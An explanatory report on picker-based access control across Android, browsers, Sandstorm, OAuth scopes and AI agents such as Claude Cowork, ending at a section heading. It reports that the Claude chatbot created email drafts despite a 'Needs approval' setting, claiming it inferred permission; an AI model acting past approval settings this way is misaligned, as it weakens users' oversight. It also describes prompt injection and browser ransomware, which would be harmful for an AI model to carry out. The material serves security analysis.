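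Android 17, released in 2026, has a new contact picker that deals with this. The Android Open Source Project's *Android Contact Picker* describes the following steps.

1. The app requests particular fields, such as phone numbers.
2. The picker displays contacts that have those fields and tells the user which fields the app wants.
3. The user selects up to 50 people by default, or up to 100 if the app requests it.
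4. The picker records the selection in a session that belongs to this app. Only the system's picker has permission to create sessions.
5. The app receives a content address with temporary read access to the requested fields of those contacts.

The user decides which contacts to share, while the app decides which of their details to request. An app that needs only a phone number could also request email addresses, and the user would have to notice this in the picker's privacy banner. Still, sharing one contact's phone number no longer exposes the rest of that contact's record.

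Android regularly deletes session data more than 24 hours old, and developers are supposed to save the contact details as soon as they arrive. This short access period stops the app from reading later changes, but the app can still keep a phone number for years. Ending access achieves much less for a phone number, which rarely changes, than for a file the user keeps editing, where it protects every later version.

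The new picker also handles many older requests. Android Authority found in a test version that Google had registered it for the existing pick intent with a higher priority than other apps, so Android would choose it first. Manufacturers must include the picker in phones with Android 17. An app can still request the full permission and refuse to work if someone won't share all their contacts, so Privacy Guides' *Android 17 Beta Introduces the Contact Picker and the Local Network Permission* (2026) was too optimistic in welcoming the picker as an end to this practice.

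### Location and paste buttons

The location button, introduced in iOS 15 in 2021, is one of two access control gadgets Apple brought to phones. Tapping it gives an app the user's location. The first tap in an app brings up a confirmation prompt, and each later tap grants one-time access without another prompt. Developers can change the button's colors and choose from a few labels, but a tap doesn't grant access if the button is hard to read or something covers it.

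In iOS 16, Apple added a system paste button. iOS normally prompts the user when an app tries to read something copied from another app, but if the user taps this button, the app receives the clipboard's contents without a prompt. Many people in Roesner and colleagues' survey thought the clipboard already worked in roughly this way.

Android 17 has a location button too. Google's *Request session-based location access with the location button* lists uses such as finding nearby restaurants or filling in a delivery address. The system draws the button, but developers can set its colors, outline and shape, and select a label such as "Share precise location". According to the Android Developers Blog (2026), they can't remove or alter the location icon, and the system controls the text size. Among the options Roesner and colleagues had considered, Android uses a fixed choice of appearances rather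 than a review of each design.

Tapping the location button gives the app access to the user's location for one session. That is more access than the app needs to list nearby restaurants, because it could read the location again while it remains open. A developer can add a flag to the app's permission declaration so that the app can get precise location only through the button. Without the flag, the app may have another way to get it. On Android 16 and earlier, the app draws its own version of the button, and tapping it opens the ordinary permission prompt.

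The button doesn't remove every dialog on Android 17 either. A comment in Google's sample code describes the user tapping the button and then responding to a permission dialog. Google promises fewer repeated prompts, so the main benefit may come after the first use.

### Rules that require pickers

A picker doesn't protect users if developers keep requesting broad permissions instead, so Google has changed its Play store rules. In April 2025, van Maaren and Aliabadi Walker (2025), in *Prioritize media privacy with Android Photo Picker and build user trust*, urged developers to use the photo picker, partly because users worry about which files apps can access. At the time, Google was about to make its photo rule mandatory for all developers. It has since set dates for three newer rules, which the table lists after the photo rule.

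| Data | Rule for apps in the Play store | In full effect |
|---|---|---|
| Photos and videos | Use a system picker unless the app's main purpose needs broader access | May 28, 2025 |
| Contacts | Use the contact picker unless the app needs broad access | January 27, 2027 |
| Precise location, once or infrequently | Use the location button | January 27, 2027 |
| Devices on the local network | Use a device picker unless it is insufficient for the app's main purpose | August 25, 2027 |

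The last three rules apply to apps that target Android 17 or later. Google announced the contact and location rules on April 15, 2026, and planned to enforce them from October 28, but later postponed enforcement of both by three months. A similar rule already bars apps from requesting Android's permission to access all files if their users only select individual files.

Developers who want to keep a broad permission must submit a declaration explaining why the picker is insufficient. Google's *Understanding restricted permissions with minimum scope alternatives* states that a company can't avoid this requirement by citing its own picker. This matters because an app that draws its own picker must be able to read everything the picker displays. Private apps and apps for managing a company's devices are exempt.

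Unlike a sandbox, these rules can't prevent an app from requesting a broad permission when a picker would do, because Android still has those permissions. Google has to catch the app during review and can remove it from the store. Apps from elsewhere don't face that review. But the rules can give developers a reason to change a working app, and the lack of such a reason was the main difficulty with pickers on the desktop.

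Companies that make app-building tools have to do some of the work. In *New Location Permission Options When Publishing Android Apps*, Adalo told its customers that approximate location was now the default and that they would have to turn on precise location themselves. GoodBarber planned to add Android's location button to the engine that generates its customers' apps, so no one would need to change each app separately. One such change can reach many apps, but neither company reported how many apps had given up precise location.

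The exceptions to the contact rule could still be large. Google's declaration form lists backup and spam blocking, which need more than a few chosen contacts. It also lists friend matching, the use that worried social app developers when Apple introduced partial access. The form also covers "personal assistants", meaning AI agents that need deep access to contacts for commands such as "Call them at". An assistant may need to search the address book to work out which Anna its user means, but the broad permission also lets it read everyone else's details.

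## Browsers and online accounts, 2010 to 2026

Browsers had a file picker long before phones did. A web page may come from anyone, so browsers don't let it open files on the user's computer. Since the 1990s, however, HTML has included a file input, a button that a page can display for uploads. When the user clicks it, the browser opens a picker, and the page can then read only the file the user selects.

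O'Callahan (2011), then a Firefox developer, wrote in *Permissions For Web Applications* that the file input had "accidentally invented an excellent permissions model". O'Callahan was arguing against proposals to give web apps a list of permissions in advance, as Android did at the time. Users couldn't tell why a music app needed to know the phone's identity, and if they refused, they couldn't use the app.

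O'Callahan wanted browsers to have more inputs that worked like the file input. Someone had proposed a permission that would let a page read the user's phone number. O'Callahan suggested an ordinary phone number field instead, with an on-screen keyboard that offered the user's contacts and a "my number" button. The page would receive only the number the user entered, which didn't have to be their own. A reader suggested a similar input for location, years before phones had location buttons.

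O'Callahan did not think every click should count as consent, because a page can easily get people to click. A careless click on a file input only opens the picker, where the user still has to select a file.

The file input also does not keep permission between visits, so the user has to pick the file again each time. The page cannot save changes to the original file either. An online text editor can only offer the edited version as a download, which leaves the user with two copies. The input was of little use for photos and documents that people kept on other websites.

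### Web Introducer

Tyler Close, a Google engineer, tried to solve the problem of data on other websites with Web Introducer, which let a page request access that the user already had at another site. He announced it in December 2010 in *Web browser Powerbox implementation* (Close, 2010). A photo gallery, for example, could register with the browser as a provider of images. A page that needed an image then went through these steps.

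1. The page requests an image, without naming a provider.
2. The browser lists the user's image providers in a drop-down menu.
3. The user selects one, and the browser loads it in a frame or a new window.
4. The provider accepts the connection, perhaps after the user has picked an image there.
5. The browser gives the page and the provider a channel through which they can exchange messages.

Close used a menu instead of a separate window so that granting access would take a single click. He hoped this would make it practical to grant even very small amounts of access.

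One of the first testers, Mike Stay, got stuck at registration. The site's address was provider1.web-send.org, but a bar on the page offered him "Example Share" and "I'm not sure". Close wanted users to check that the name was the one they expected for the site. Stay couldn't see a connection between the name and the address, and didn't know that his answer would add the site to a menu. After he chose "Example Share", the menu's default services disappeared, although he used several of them. Close had hidden them to reduce clutter.

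Stay had difficulty mainly because he didn't know why he was answering the question. Close thought Stay was confused because he knew too much, since a typical user wouldn't care what a provider was, but a typical user would probably have known even less about the question's purpose. The file picker avoids this problem because people already know what will happen when they choose a file.

Programmers also had trouble with Web Introducer. Mike Hanson of Mozilla tried to build it into Firefox and wrote in *Feedback on Web-send Introducer from experimental implementation in Firefox* (Hanson, 2011) that the sequence of steps was "confusing and difficult to implement" because the specification never set it out in one place. The provider's frame also became part of the requesting page before that page could control its layout. Close added a description of the sequence and required the frame to start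 with no height or width.

Claes (2011, *Prototyping*) built a page that could request a picture from an online gallery or an Android phone's camera. The user had to click once to start the request and again to open the menu. Close explained that a page could not open a drop-down menu itself, and that these menus were the only protection against clickjacking in the browsers of the time. A version built into the browser would not need the second click. Close (2011, *Early Chromium prototype*) reported that by May he had updated the specification to match a version for Chrome.

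Web Introducer did not catch on. Paul Kinlan, also at Google, had put aside his own project, Web Intents, to support it. In *Web Intents*, Kinlan wrote only that this "didn't quite work out" and that he had gone back to his earlier project, which was inspired by Android's intents. In an example from the Chromium Blog (2011), a page sends an image to a service the user has selected, which adds captions and sends back the result. The page already has the image, so the user's selection determines who receives a copy. Neither site gets lasting access to anything at the other.

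### Sandstorm's powerbox

Sandstorm, an open-source platform for running web apps on one's own server, has a powerbox that can grant lasting access to other apps and online services. Sandstorm runs each document, or other unit of an app's data, in a separate sandbox called a grain. A grain starts isolated from the internet and other grains, and must use the powerbox to get any connection.

Suppose an app needs to add events to the user's calendar. The app doesn't know the calendar's address or which program the user keeps it in, and the user may have several calendars. So the app requests any object that supports a particular calendar interface.

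1. The app, running in the user's browser, sends Sandstorm a description of the interface it needs. It also supplies a label, such as "your calendar, for adding events".
2. Sandstorm displays the matching objects.
3. The user picks one, and no permission prompt appears.
4. The app receives a claim token, which works only in the user's current session.
5. The app's server exchanges the claim token for an access token, which does not expire, and stores it.
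6. Whenever the app uses the calendar, it attaches the access token to its request, and Sandstorm forwards the request to the calendar the user picked.

In the last step, Sandstorm ignores the web address in the app's request and uses only the token to determine where to send the request. The token is therefore a capability in the full sense, unlike the addresses that Flatpak and Android give to apps. This prevents the kind of mix-up that produced Hardy's confused deputy.

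The provider can offer versions of the same object that grant less access. In Sandstorm's example, a calendar app offers both "Read-only access to calendar" and "Full access to calendar". If both match the request, the user selects the calendar and then picks between them. This settles the question of read or write access that had troubled Flatpak's developers. The user has to make an extra decision, but the choices are specific, and Sandstorm presents them only when there is more than one.

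A provider may also display its own picker inside the powerbox, for example to let the user select part of the provider's data. Roesner and colleagues had proposed a similar arrangement for content from different programs. The Sandstorm app Collections uses the powerbox to build lists of grains. It stores a capability for each grain the user adds and can later open that grain for the user.

Sandstorm lists each grain's connections with their labels, and the user can revoke any connection. The app writes its own labels, so a dishonest app could give a misleading reason for a connection. Sandstorm also revokes some connections automatically. When an app exchanges a claim token, it can name permissions that the user who made the selection must keep. If that user loses one of them, or loses access to the grain, the connection ends. Otherwise, someone who had left a shared project could still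 influence it through a calendar they had connected.

The powerbox also covers internet access, which Polaris did not restrict. A grain that has received a private document can't send it to an outside server unless the user has granted a connection that allows it.

The main practical difficulty is that developers have to agree on interfaces. Sandstorm can offer a calendar only if the calendar's developer has declared an interface that matches the request. Most developers can use ordinary web requests through a bridge that Sandstorm provides, but they still have to write a formal description of what they want. Most of this work is unnecessary for files because almost every program can already read and write them.

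### The File System Access API

Chrome 86 introduced the File System Access API, which lets websites edit files on the user's computer and is a more powerful alternative to the file input. Chrome for Developers' *The File System Access API* (2024) explains that a site can open a file picker only after the user does something on the page, such as clicking a button. The site can suggest a starting folder or restrict the types of files that appear. Once the user selects a file, the site receives a file handle.

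With this handle, the site can read the file at once. When the site first tries to save changes to the file, the browser asks the user to allow or refuse. Saving a new file through a save picker needs no prompt, because the user has already chosen to write there. Under the draft specification, *File System Access*, if the user selects an existing file in the save picker, the browser empties it before giving the site the handle.

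The separate prompt for writing lets a user open a photo without allowing the site to alter it. But it is also the kind of yes-or-no question that powerboxes were supposed to make unnecessary. A site can request read and write access together when the user opens a file. This saves a prompt, but the user then has to decide whether to allow changes before making any.

For a folder, the site receives a handle that lets it list and open everything inside, including nested folders. After the user picks the folder, Chrome asks whether the site may view it. *Controlling Access to Powerful Web Platform Features*, Chromium's guidelines by dominickn, advises against combining a permission prompt with a picker, because the extra question does little for security. A second question is easier to justify for folders, since users can't tell from a folder's name how much it contains. The prompt would help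 more if it told the user how many files the site would get.

A site with write access to a folder can also create and delete files there. In *Intent to Ship*, Sullivan (2022) announced plans for Chrome 105 to let sites get read and write access to a folder together. The draft specification allows the browser to combine the read and write requests in one prompt.

A site can store a handle in the browser and use it in its other pages, but can't pass it to a different site. A frame from another site, such as an advertisement, can't open a picker or request more access. Roesner and colleagues proposed a similar default rule for programs inside other programs.

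### Lasting access to files

Before Chrome 122, a site lost access to the user's files when the user closed its last tab. It could keep the handles, but on the next visit a handle only identified the file and was no longer a full capability, because the site needed the user's permission again to open the file. Chrome for Developers' *Persistent permissions for the File System Access API* describes how tiring this was in the web version of Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor. Users could see the folder they had worked on the day before, but had to approve access each time they returned.

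Since Chrome 122, a site that tries to use a stored handle can bring up a prompt with three choices: "Allow this time", "Allow on every visit" and "Don't allow". The prompt lists all the files and folders the site had access to before, even if the site requests only one of them. A user who returns to edit one file can therefore restore access to a set of older selections.

Once a user chooses "Allow on every visit" for a site, the site also keeps access to files and folders the user opens there later, until the user revokes it. If the user has installed the site as an app, Chrome makes its access last without showing the three choices.

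This departed from dominickn's guidelines, which allowed only installed apps to get lasting access to powerful new features. The guidelines treated installation as evidence that the user wanted to keep the app. Chrome's designers evidently decided that asking the user directly was enough, and developers had strongly requested the change. User research mentioned in Chrome for Developers' *One-time permissions in Chrome* supports the option to allow access only once, because it found that people often weren't ready to make a permanent decision about a site.

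Chrome makes these grants easier to manage than macOS or Windows does. An icon in the address bar shows that a site can edit files, and the site's settings list everything the site can still open. The user can revoke access to each item individually. Chrome may also end temporary access automatically when a tab has been in the background for a while.

Firefox and Safari don't offer the pickers for editing files, and Brave, which shares most of its code with Chrome, keeps them off by default. Mozilla classified the interface as harmful because it doubted that "meaningful end-user consent is possible to obtain". In those browsers, people still choose files through the file input and get edited files back as downloads.

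### What the user gives away with a folder

Selecting a folder can give a site access to thousands of files the user has forgotten, and to files that don't exist yet. For example, a site with lasting access to a folder of scanned letters can read next year's tax return as soon as the user saves it there, though the user couldn't have had that document in mind when selecting the folder.

Some programs need a whole folder. Code editors, and AI agents that run in a browser on a chosen folder, have to open a project's files, create new ones and follow references between them. Picking each file separately would be impractical, and the user often doesn't know in advance which ones the program will need.

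Under the draft specification, users may grant more access than they intended, so it recommends that browsers block especially sensitive places, such as those containing passwords or the browser's own data. In an early review of the *Native File System API* by the W3C TAG, a group that advises on the design of web standards, one member was not convinced that the safeguards would protect a user's home folder. The draft's restrictions also did not yet apply to folders dragged onto a page, so a user could drag in a folder that the picker would have blocked.

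Oz, Aris and colleagues (2023), in *RøB*, tested how well such restrictions protect against ransomware. They built a test site and gave it access to folders on Windows, Linux and macOS computers. The 29 folders included some on external drives, a shared network folder and folders that synchronize with five cloud storage services. They also tested five commercial antivirus products.

The browser blocked access to the most sensitive locations, such as the user's home folder. It also blocked Documents, Desktop and Downloads, but not the folders inside them, so it protected a loose file on the desktop but not one in a desktop folder. It allowed full access to Pictures, Music and Videos on all three systems. The test site could also encrypt the files in selected folders on external drives and the network.

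None of the five antivirus products detected the attack. The cloud services copied the encrypted files to their online storage, as they would any other change. Google Drive, Microsoft OneDrive and Dropbox kept earlier versions that users could restore, although users might lose recent changes. Apple's iCloud and Box's Individual plan offered no such recovery in the tests.

Oz and colleagues selected the folders and approved the prompts themselves, so their results show how much damage can follow a mistaken selection but not how often people would make one. The attack also requires permission to write. If a user picks the folder but refuses that permission, the site cannot change the files, though it can still read them and send copies elsewhere.

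When the researchers contacted Google in 2022, a developer replied that the specification already acknowledged ransomware, according to the exchange in *About Security of File System Access API* (Oz, 2022). After further discussions, the interface's developers agreed to describe the danger more fully. The researchers proposed clearer warnings and two kinds of monitoring. A follow-up, *Ransomware over Modern Web Browsers* (Oz, Aris and colleagues, 2025), reported that a detector called broguard recognized such attacks with more than 99 percent accuracy, which may still not be enough in everyday use. If one site in 10,000 were malicious and the detector wrongly flagged 1 percent of the others, it would raise about 100 false alarms for every real attack.

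The risk has since reached phones. Chrome 132 brought the full interface to Android, and *When AI Invents the Attack*, by the computer security company Check Point, reports that websites can request the folder containing a phone's photos. The company began investigating after finding the idea in a mostly unworkable malicious program that an AI model had written. Bukhteyev published the research on July 1, 2026, in *Browser-Only Ransomware*. A controlled demonstration succeeded, but the company had found no evidence of criminals using the technique.

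Check Point advises people to select an empty folder when they try an unfamiliar site, and to keep backups. An empty folder works well for a site that only has to save results, and the user can copy in the few files it needs. Backups and earlier versions help with sites that need the real folder. O'Callahan argued in 2011 that browsers could skip permission requests for actions that users could easily notice and undo. Good version histories bring changes to files closer to that standard, but they can't undo the copying of a file by a site.

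### Consent screens for online accounts

Many people now keep their documents and mail in online accounts, and a file picker on their own computer can't give apps access to them. Most services instead use OAuth, a standard way for a user to give an app access to an account without revealing the password. The app sends the user to the service's website, which displays a consent screen. If the user agrees, the app receives a token that works for certain scopes, which are named sets of permissions, such as reading all mail.

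The app's developer chooses the scopes, though the user can usually see what they allow, so a consent screen is closer to a permission list than to a picker. Google sorts its scopes into three categories, and the table gives examples from Google's *Requesting Minimum Scopes*.

| Scope | What the app can do | Category |
|---|---|---|
| `drive` | See, change, delete and share all files in Google Drive | Restricted |
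| `drive.readonly` | See and download all files | Restricted |
| `drive.file` | Manage files and folders that the user opens or creates with the app | Non-sensitive |
| `mail.google.com` | Use the whole mailbox and permanently delete messages | Restricted |
| `gmail.readonly` | Read all messages | Restricted |
| `gmail.send` | Send messages without reading the mailbox | Sensitive |

The consent text for full Drive access warns that a drive may contain financial records, medical reports, photos or tax information. This is more informative than the old Android permission for "external storage", but someone who only wants to send an app one spreadsheet can act on the warning only by refusing access. Many of the connectors that link AI agents to drives and mailboxes use consent screens like this.

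### Google Picker

For Drive, Google also offers selection inside the account. An app on a computer or phone uses Google Picker as follows.

1. The app opens Google's OAuth page in the browser and requests the `drive.file` scope. It can't combine this with any other scope.
2. The user signs in and agrees to the request.
3. Google displays the user's Drive, and the user picks one or more files. The app can allow folders too.
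4. Google sends the browser back to the app with the identifiers of the selected files and a code.
5. The app exchanges the code for a token, which it uses together with the identifiers to open the files.

Google's own page displays the drive, so the app has no access to the rest of the user's files. The user must still accept a consent screen before picking, so the process combines a prompt with a picker. The prompt at least identifies the app that will receive the files, which matters more online, where the user has left the app for another website.

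The identifier specifies one file, while the token grants access to every file the user has opened to that app, so neither is a complete capability. An app could therefore mix up two of these files, although it couldn't open one the user had never shared with it. Sandstorm's access tokens each identify a single object, which avoids such mix-ups.

An app can also give the picker a list of file identifiers, and the picker then displays only those files. This is convenient if the app already has a link to the document it needs. But if the list contains one file, the app has chosen the file and the user only confirms it, much as in an ordinary permission prompt. Seaborn had ruled out default filenames for this reason.

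Google's list of scopes has no read-only version of `drive.file`. An app that only needs to read one letter can get either permission to change and delete that letter or read-only access to the entire drive (`drive.readonly`). The first is usually much safer, but letting users limit both the files and the operations would be better still. Google recommends `drive.readonly` only when selecting individual files does not suit the app's purpose.

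Google's rules push developers toward the narrower scope, as its Play store rules do for photos and contacts. An app whose users only upload, download or delete particular files should not request the whole drive. If a reviewer objects, the developer must switch or explain why the narrower scope is not enough. Developers can also save money and time by requesting `drive.file`, because restricted scopes can require a security assessment by an outside company and `drive.file` does not. A file picker gives users no protection in an app that also requests the entire drive, which Google notes some apps do by mistake.

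### Repositories and mailboxes

Programmers use GitHub to store and share code in repositories, each of which holds one project's files and their history. An app that uses ordinary OAuth can request the `repo` scope, which gives it read and write access to every repository the user can use, including private ones. A newer type of integration, called a GitHub App, lets the person installing it grant access to all repositories or only selected ones, and change the selection later. The developer decides which operations the app requests, such as reading code or writing comments, and the user selects the repositories where it may perform them.

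A repository is a container, like a folder, so selecting one also grants access to files that people add later. But repositories usually have clearer boundaries than a folder like Downloads, because programmers create them to keep projects apart. A repository for a website's code, for example, is unlikely to contain its owner's tax return. Selecting all repositories grants much broader access, since it also covers projects the user hasn't started yet.

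Mail is harder to divide in this way. Google's scopes mostly separate kinds of operations, such as reading and sending, but the reading scopes cover the whole mailbox. An app that connects through IMAP, an older standard for reading mail, needs the broadest scope, even if it never deletes anything. Selecting individual messages would suit a program that summarizes a single conversation, but not one that has to notice new bills as they arrive.

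Gmail add-ons, small programs that appear beside a message, come closer to a powerbox. One of their scopes lets them view messages only when the user interacts with the add-on, while a similar scope works whenever the add-on is running. Google classifies the first as non-sensitive and the second as "sensitive," a category it reviews more closely. This matches the distinction Roesner and colleagues drew between access that follows a user's action and access that does not.

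The `gmail.send` scope is narrower than full access because it doesn't let an app read the user's mail, but the app can still write to anyone in the user's name. Yee's mail handle from 2004 would have let the app write only to the address the user had picked.

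## How agents obtained access to files and accounts in 2025 and 2026

Someone who wants an AI agent to prepare a tax return might attach a letter, share a folder of receipts, connect a mailbox and let the agent use a browser signed in to their bank. Anthropic's AI assistant, Claude, can use all of these. The company's main product for such work, Claude Cowork, began as a preview for Mac users on January 12, 2026, according to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026). Attaching a file gives Claude only what the user picked. A shared folder usually gives it more than the task requires, and a mailbox or a signed-in browser gives it much more.

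### Attached files and connected folders

Attaching a file to a conversation works much like a browser's file input. The user picks the file and Claude works on a copy, so it can't damage the original. In a version of the desktop app for companies, administrators can turn on a sandbox where Claude can run code on a session's attachments (Anthropic, 2026). But attachments are awkward when Claude has to work with hundreds of receipts and save its results beside them.

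Users can connect a folder to Claude Cowork. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on web, desktop, and mobile*, since October 6, 2026, new tasks on individual plans have run on Anthropic's servers instead of the user's computer.

1. The user connects a folder in the Claude desktop app and describes a task.
2. Claude works on the task in a temporary sandbox on Anthropic's servers.
3. When Claude needs a file, the request goes to the desktop app on the user's computer.
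4. The app checks that the file is in a connected folder and that the user's settings allow the operation.
5. The app sends a copy of that one file to the sandbox. Claude can also write changes back to the folder through the app.

The desktop app acts as a powerbox for folders. The user grants access by selecting a folder, and Anthropic's software enforces the limit, so a flaw in the app could expose files outside the connected folders. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* describes the same kind of check for older tasks that still run on the user's computer.

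For new tasks, the check at least runs on a different computer from the model. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) found no such separation in OpenClaw and three similar agents, which people run on their own computers and extend with third-party add-ons. In all four, the code that controls access to files has the same privileges as the code that processes input, so an attacker who takes over the input-processing code may be able to bypass the access controls.

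Once a user connects a folder, Claude can read and change everything in it, including files the user adds later. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely*, Claude can also permanently delete files there, but only after the user agrees to a separate prompt. Anthropic recommends creating a folder just for Claude, much as Check Point advised people to give unfamiliar websites an empty folder.

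Companies that run Claude through another provider can limit which folders their employees may connect and make some of them read-only. Anthropic warns these companies not to allow a whole home folder, because it contains login keys, which the attacker in Seaborn's spreadsheet example wanted. The app follows every path to its real location before checking it, so Claude can't use a link inside an allowed folder to reach files outside it.

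Claude can apparently also propose a folder for the user to approve, instead of waiting for the user to choose one. Anthropic's changelog for the desktop app mentions a "folder access approval card" that shows file paths. This is closer to a permission prompt than to a picker. In the version for companies, Anthropic doesn't allow this for network drives on Windows, which only the user can attach, through the folder picker.

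Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, has weaker limits. Anthropic's *Navigating the Claude desktop app* describes it as having full access to the user's file system. The commands it runs open files by name, as `cp` does. Even where a company restricts which folders Claude Code can use, these commands can normally read files elsewhere, and on Windows the restriction doesn't confine them at all. An administrator can require approval for reading files outside the working folders, but on Windows this applies only to commands that Claude Code recognizes as reading such files or can't analyze.

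### Connectors to online accounts

To set up a connector, the user usually gives consent on a screen at the service, such as Google or Slack. Claude then has the same access as the user's own account, according to Anthropic's *Use connectors to extend Claude's capabilities*. The service enforces this limit, so Claude can't open a file that the user couldn't. The user selects the service, and Claude selects the messages or documents within it.

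Within that limit, users can allow or block each tool, which is an action such as searching or sending mail. A company can let Claude search its employees' email but not send any. This is attenuation by operation, and Claude can still read every message. Users can also switch a connector on for a single conversation, or disconnect it to end access. Once they connect an app, however, Claude can use it in a conversation without the user naming it.

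Anthropic keeps the tokens for connectors out of the sandbox and makes the requests from its own servers, so code that Claude runs can't copy a token and send it to someone else. However, a company's custom connector may use one shared credential for everyone, in which case it can reach everything that credential covers. If that includes the salary files, an employee who can't open them could get their contents by asking Claude, which would make Claude a confused deputy in Hardy's sense.

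Most of these controls determine what Claude can read but not where the contents go. Anthropic has partly addressed this for people who use their own connectors in a Slack channel. Claude prompts them before it starts using the connectors, and they can review the results before others in the channel see them.

### Signed-in browsers and control of the screen

An agent in a signed-in browser has ambient authority. Anthropic's *Choosing between Claude Cowork or Chat* says that Claude opens pages "as you", including company dashboards and forms behind a login. The websites can't distinguish Claude's requests from the user's, so only the browser extension or the app can restrict Claude's access further.

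Anthropic's Chrome extension lets the user approve one action or always allow actions on a site. Permission for a site lasts until the user changes it in the extension's settings, and it covers whatever the user could do there, except that Anthropic still requires approval before Claude downloads a file, enters potentially sensitive information or grants an authorization. Without the last exception, an agent could click "Allow" on a consent screen and give itself, or another app, access to a whole account.

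Claude can also click and type in the user's programs. The user approves each program first, but a link in an approved program can open one that the user hasn't approved. Anthropic warns that this kind of use isn't sandboxed or limited to connected folders, and that the prompt before deleting files doesn't apply.

This kind of access is the most troublesome for a powerbox. If Claude clicks "Open" in a word processor and selects a file, the picker would treat the click as the user's. Roesner and colleagues designed their kernel to prevent one program from generating user input for another.

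### Approving actions one at a time

Prompts are supposed to let the user block unwanted actions that these broad grants allow. Cowork has three modes, which the user can change at any time, and a separate setting for each connector tool. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork* explains how the modes and settings combine.

| Tool setting | Manual mode | Auto mode | Skip mode |
|---|---|---|---|
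| Always allow | Runs | Runs without a check, unless the connector marks the tool as destructive | Runs |
| Needs approval | Prompts the user | Runs unless an automated check flags the action as risky | Runs |
| Always ask | Prompts the user | Prompts the user | Prompts the user |
| Blocked | Doesn't run | Doesn't run | Doesn't run |

Auto mode is becoming the default for everyone except enterprise customers. In this mode, "Needs approval" no longer means that the user approves anything. Users who chose "Always allow" for a tool to avoid prompts in Manual mode may not expect that, after they switch to Auto, this setting gives them less protection than "Needs approval" would.

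The automated check looks for attempts to send private data out and for signs of prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions in text it reads, such as an email. Anthropic acknowledges that the check can miss risky actions.

"Always ask", a newer setting that Anthropic is still introducing, covers a single tool, and Claude may be able to get the same information with another tool without prompting the user. The difference between permission and authority matters here because a user who wants to protect a document has to find every tool that can reach it.

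Prompts also work badly for tasks that run on a schedule, because nobody may be there to answer them. The user can choose "Allow for all scheduled runs", which lets that one task use the tool each time it runs. This resembles the scheduled access that Roesner and colleagues proposed in 2012.

Claude chooses the message to send or the file to change before it asks for approval, so the user doesn't designate anything, as with other permission prompts. Someone who clicks "Allow" without reading approves Claude's choice even if Claude made it because of text in an attacker's email.

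### A survey of 21 proposals and five products

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) compared the permissions in five commercial agents with those in 21 proposed systems. Roesner had earlier worked on access control gadgets. Starting from influential papers on agent security, the two followed citations until they had 30 proposals. They dropped nine that concerned models without tools, applied the same policy to all users or described no concrete system. Of the remaining 21, eight were peer-reviewed, 12 were preprints and one was an open-source program without a paper.

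They classified each system by how users state what they want to permit, how the system turns this into rules, and how it enforces the rules. In six systems, users write their wishes in ordinary language. In five, they choose from fixed options such as "always", "once" and "never". Another five take no statement from users and predict the policy from the request or its context. Three use labels that mark information as private or public, two let users write structured rules, and one accepts any program as a policy. One system appears twice because it offers two methods. No category covers users granting access by picking the file or contact itself, so research on agents had mostly treated granting permission as describing a policy.

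Michael and Roesner found three common aims: little work for users, policies with a formal basis, and enforcement that doesn't depend on an AI model's judgment. They concluded that no system fully achieves all three. This may be slightly too harsh, because they list one system, FORGE, under each aim. They also found that only six of the 21 systems clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later, and two of those six allow it only between sessions.

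In late May and early June 2026, Michael and Roesner examined five products: the Claude and ChatGPT chatbots, Claude Cowork, OpenAI's Codex, and ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a browser on a remote computer. They used the walkthrough method, in which researchers work through an app step by step and record what it does.

1. They set up each agent in a clean environment with a new account.
2. They looked through its menus for permission settings.
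3. They granted a few permissions, such as access to a test Gmail account or a folder on the computer.
4. They gave the agent tasks that these permissions should allow, such as drafting and sending an email.
5. They repeated the tasks under every setting, each time in a new session.
6. They revoked the access, then checked whether the tasks failed and whether the menus showed the change.

Four of the five relied on frequent prompts. ChatGPT's chat mode required approval for every action that a permission covered, and the researchers found no way to approve any in advance. In agent mode, they could not set permissions for the remote browser, and ChatGPT opened Gmail freely, although it needed permission to do so in chat mode. Codex had an automatic reviewer that was off by default, and users could turn it on only for all of a session's tools at once.

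The Claude chatbot sometimes created email drafts without asking for approval, even when "Needs approval" was selected for that action. In the browser's log, the request was marked `approvalRequired: false`. When the researchers asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from their instructions. They reproduced the behavior at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic on July 2.

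A draft does little harm, and someone who has just requested one has arguably shown that they want it, so asking again would be redundant under Yee's principle of designation. But designation requires a trusted component to establish what the user chose. Here, a language model apparently inferred the choice, and an attacker's text can influence a language model. The setting also didn't work as described to users, who could turn off the inference only by blocking the tool.

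In Cowork, the researchers could not revoke access to a folder once they had granted it. New sessions started without the old permissions, but earlier sessions still had them when reopened. The same was true of permission to delete files, although a warning in the app suggested otherwise. As far as they could tell, the only ways to remove access permanently were to use the operating system's controls, where available, or to uninstall the app.

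The walkthroughs involved no ordinary users, so they can't show how often people approve things without reading. Michael and Roesner also couldn't see the agents' code, so they couldn't easily tell an enforced rule from a model that usually complied. They listed Cowork's enforcement partly as "none", meaning that it relied on the agent to comply, but Anthropic's documentation describes checks in the desktop app. Their results agree with Zhang and Wang's survey of 18 web agents. According to Michael and Roesner, that survey found missing or deceptive ways to revoke access, and the permission that took effect was often broader than the one the user had selected.

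### What had changed by late 2026

Anthropic now documents that a "Needs approval" tool can run without a prompt in Auto and Skip modes, but that Claude should ask every time in Manual mode. "Always ask" provides the option the researchers had found missing, although Anthropic's release notes through November 12 don't mention it or connect it to their report. The walkthroughs predate the current settings, so they can't show whether Manual mode works as documented.

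It is less clear whether people can still reopen a Cowork session with its old folder permissions. On June 23, after the main walkthroughs, Anthropic added a way to delete sessions, which should prevent anyone from reopening a deleted session with those permissions. However, people on individual plans can still continue tasks they started on their computers before October 6, and those tasks may keep their old permissions.

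New Claude Cowork tasks depend on the folders connected in the desktop app. Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud* tells users to attach folders manually. But a June update stopped remote sessions from prompting again for folders the user had already trusted, so trust in a folder can outlast one session. Anthropic's safety guide recommends that users review the access they have granted but gives no steps for disconnecting a folder. Projects, which keep a set of folders and instructions together, are easier to adjust because users can change their contents after creating them.

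The move to Anthropic's servers also changes whom users have to trust. The folder stays on the computer, but Anthropic processes every file that Claude opens. Anthropic deletes its copies of those files when the user deletes the session, subject to its data retention rules. Of the 21 proposals, only GAAP treated the agent's provider as a possible adversary.

### Roots and elicitation in the Model Context Protocol

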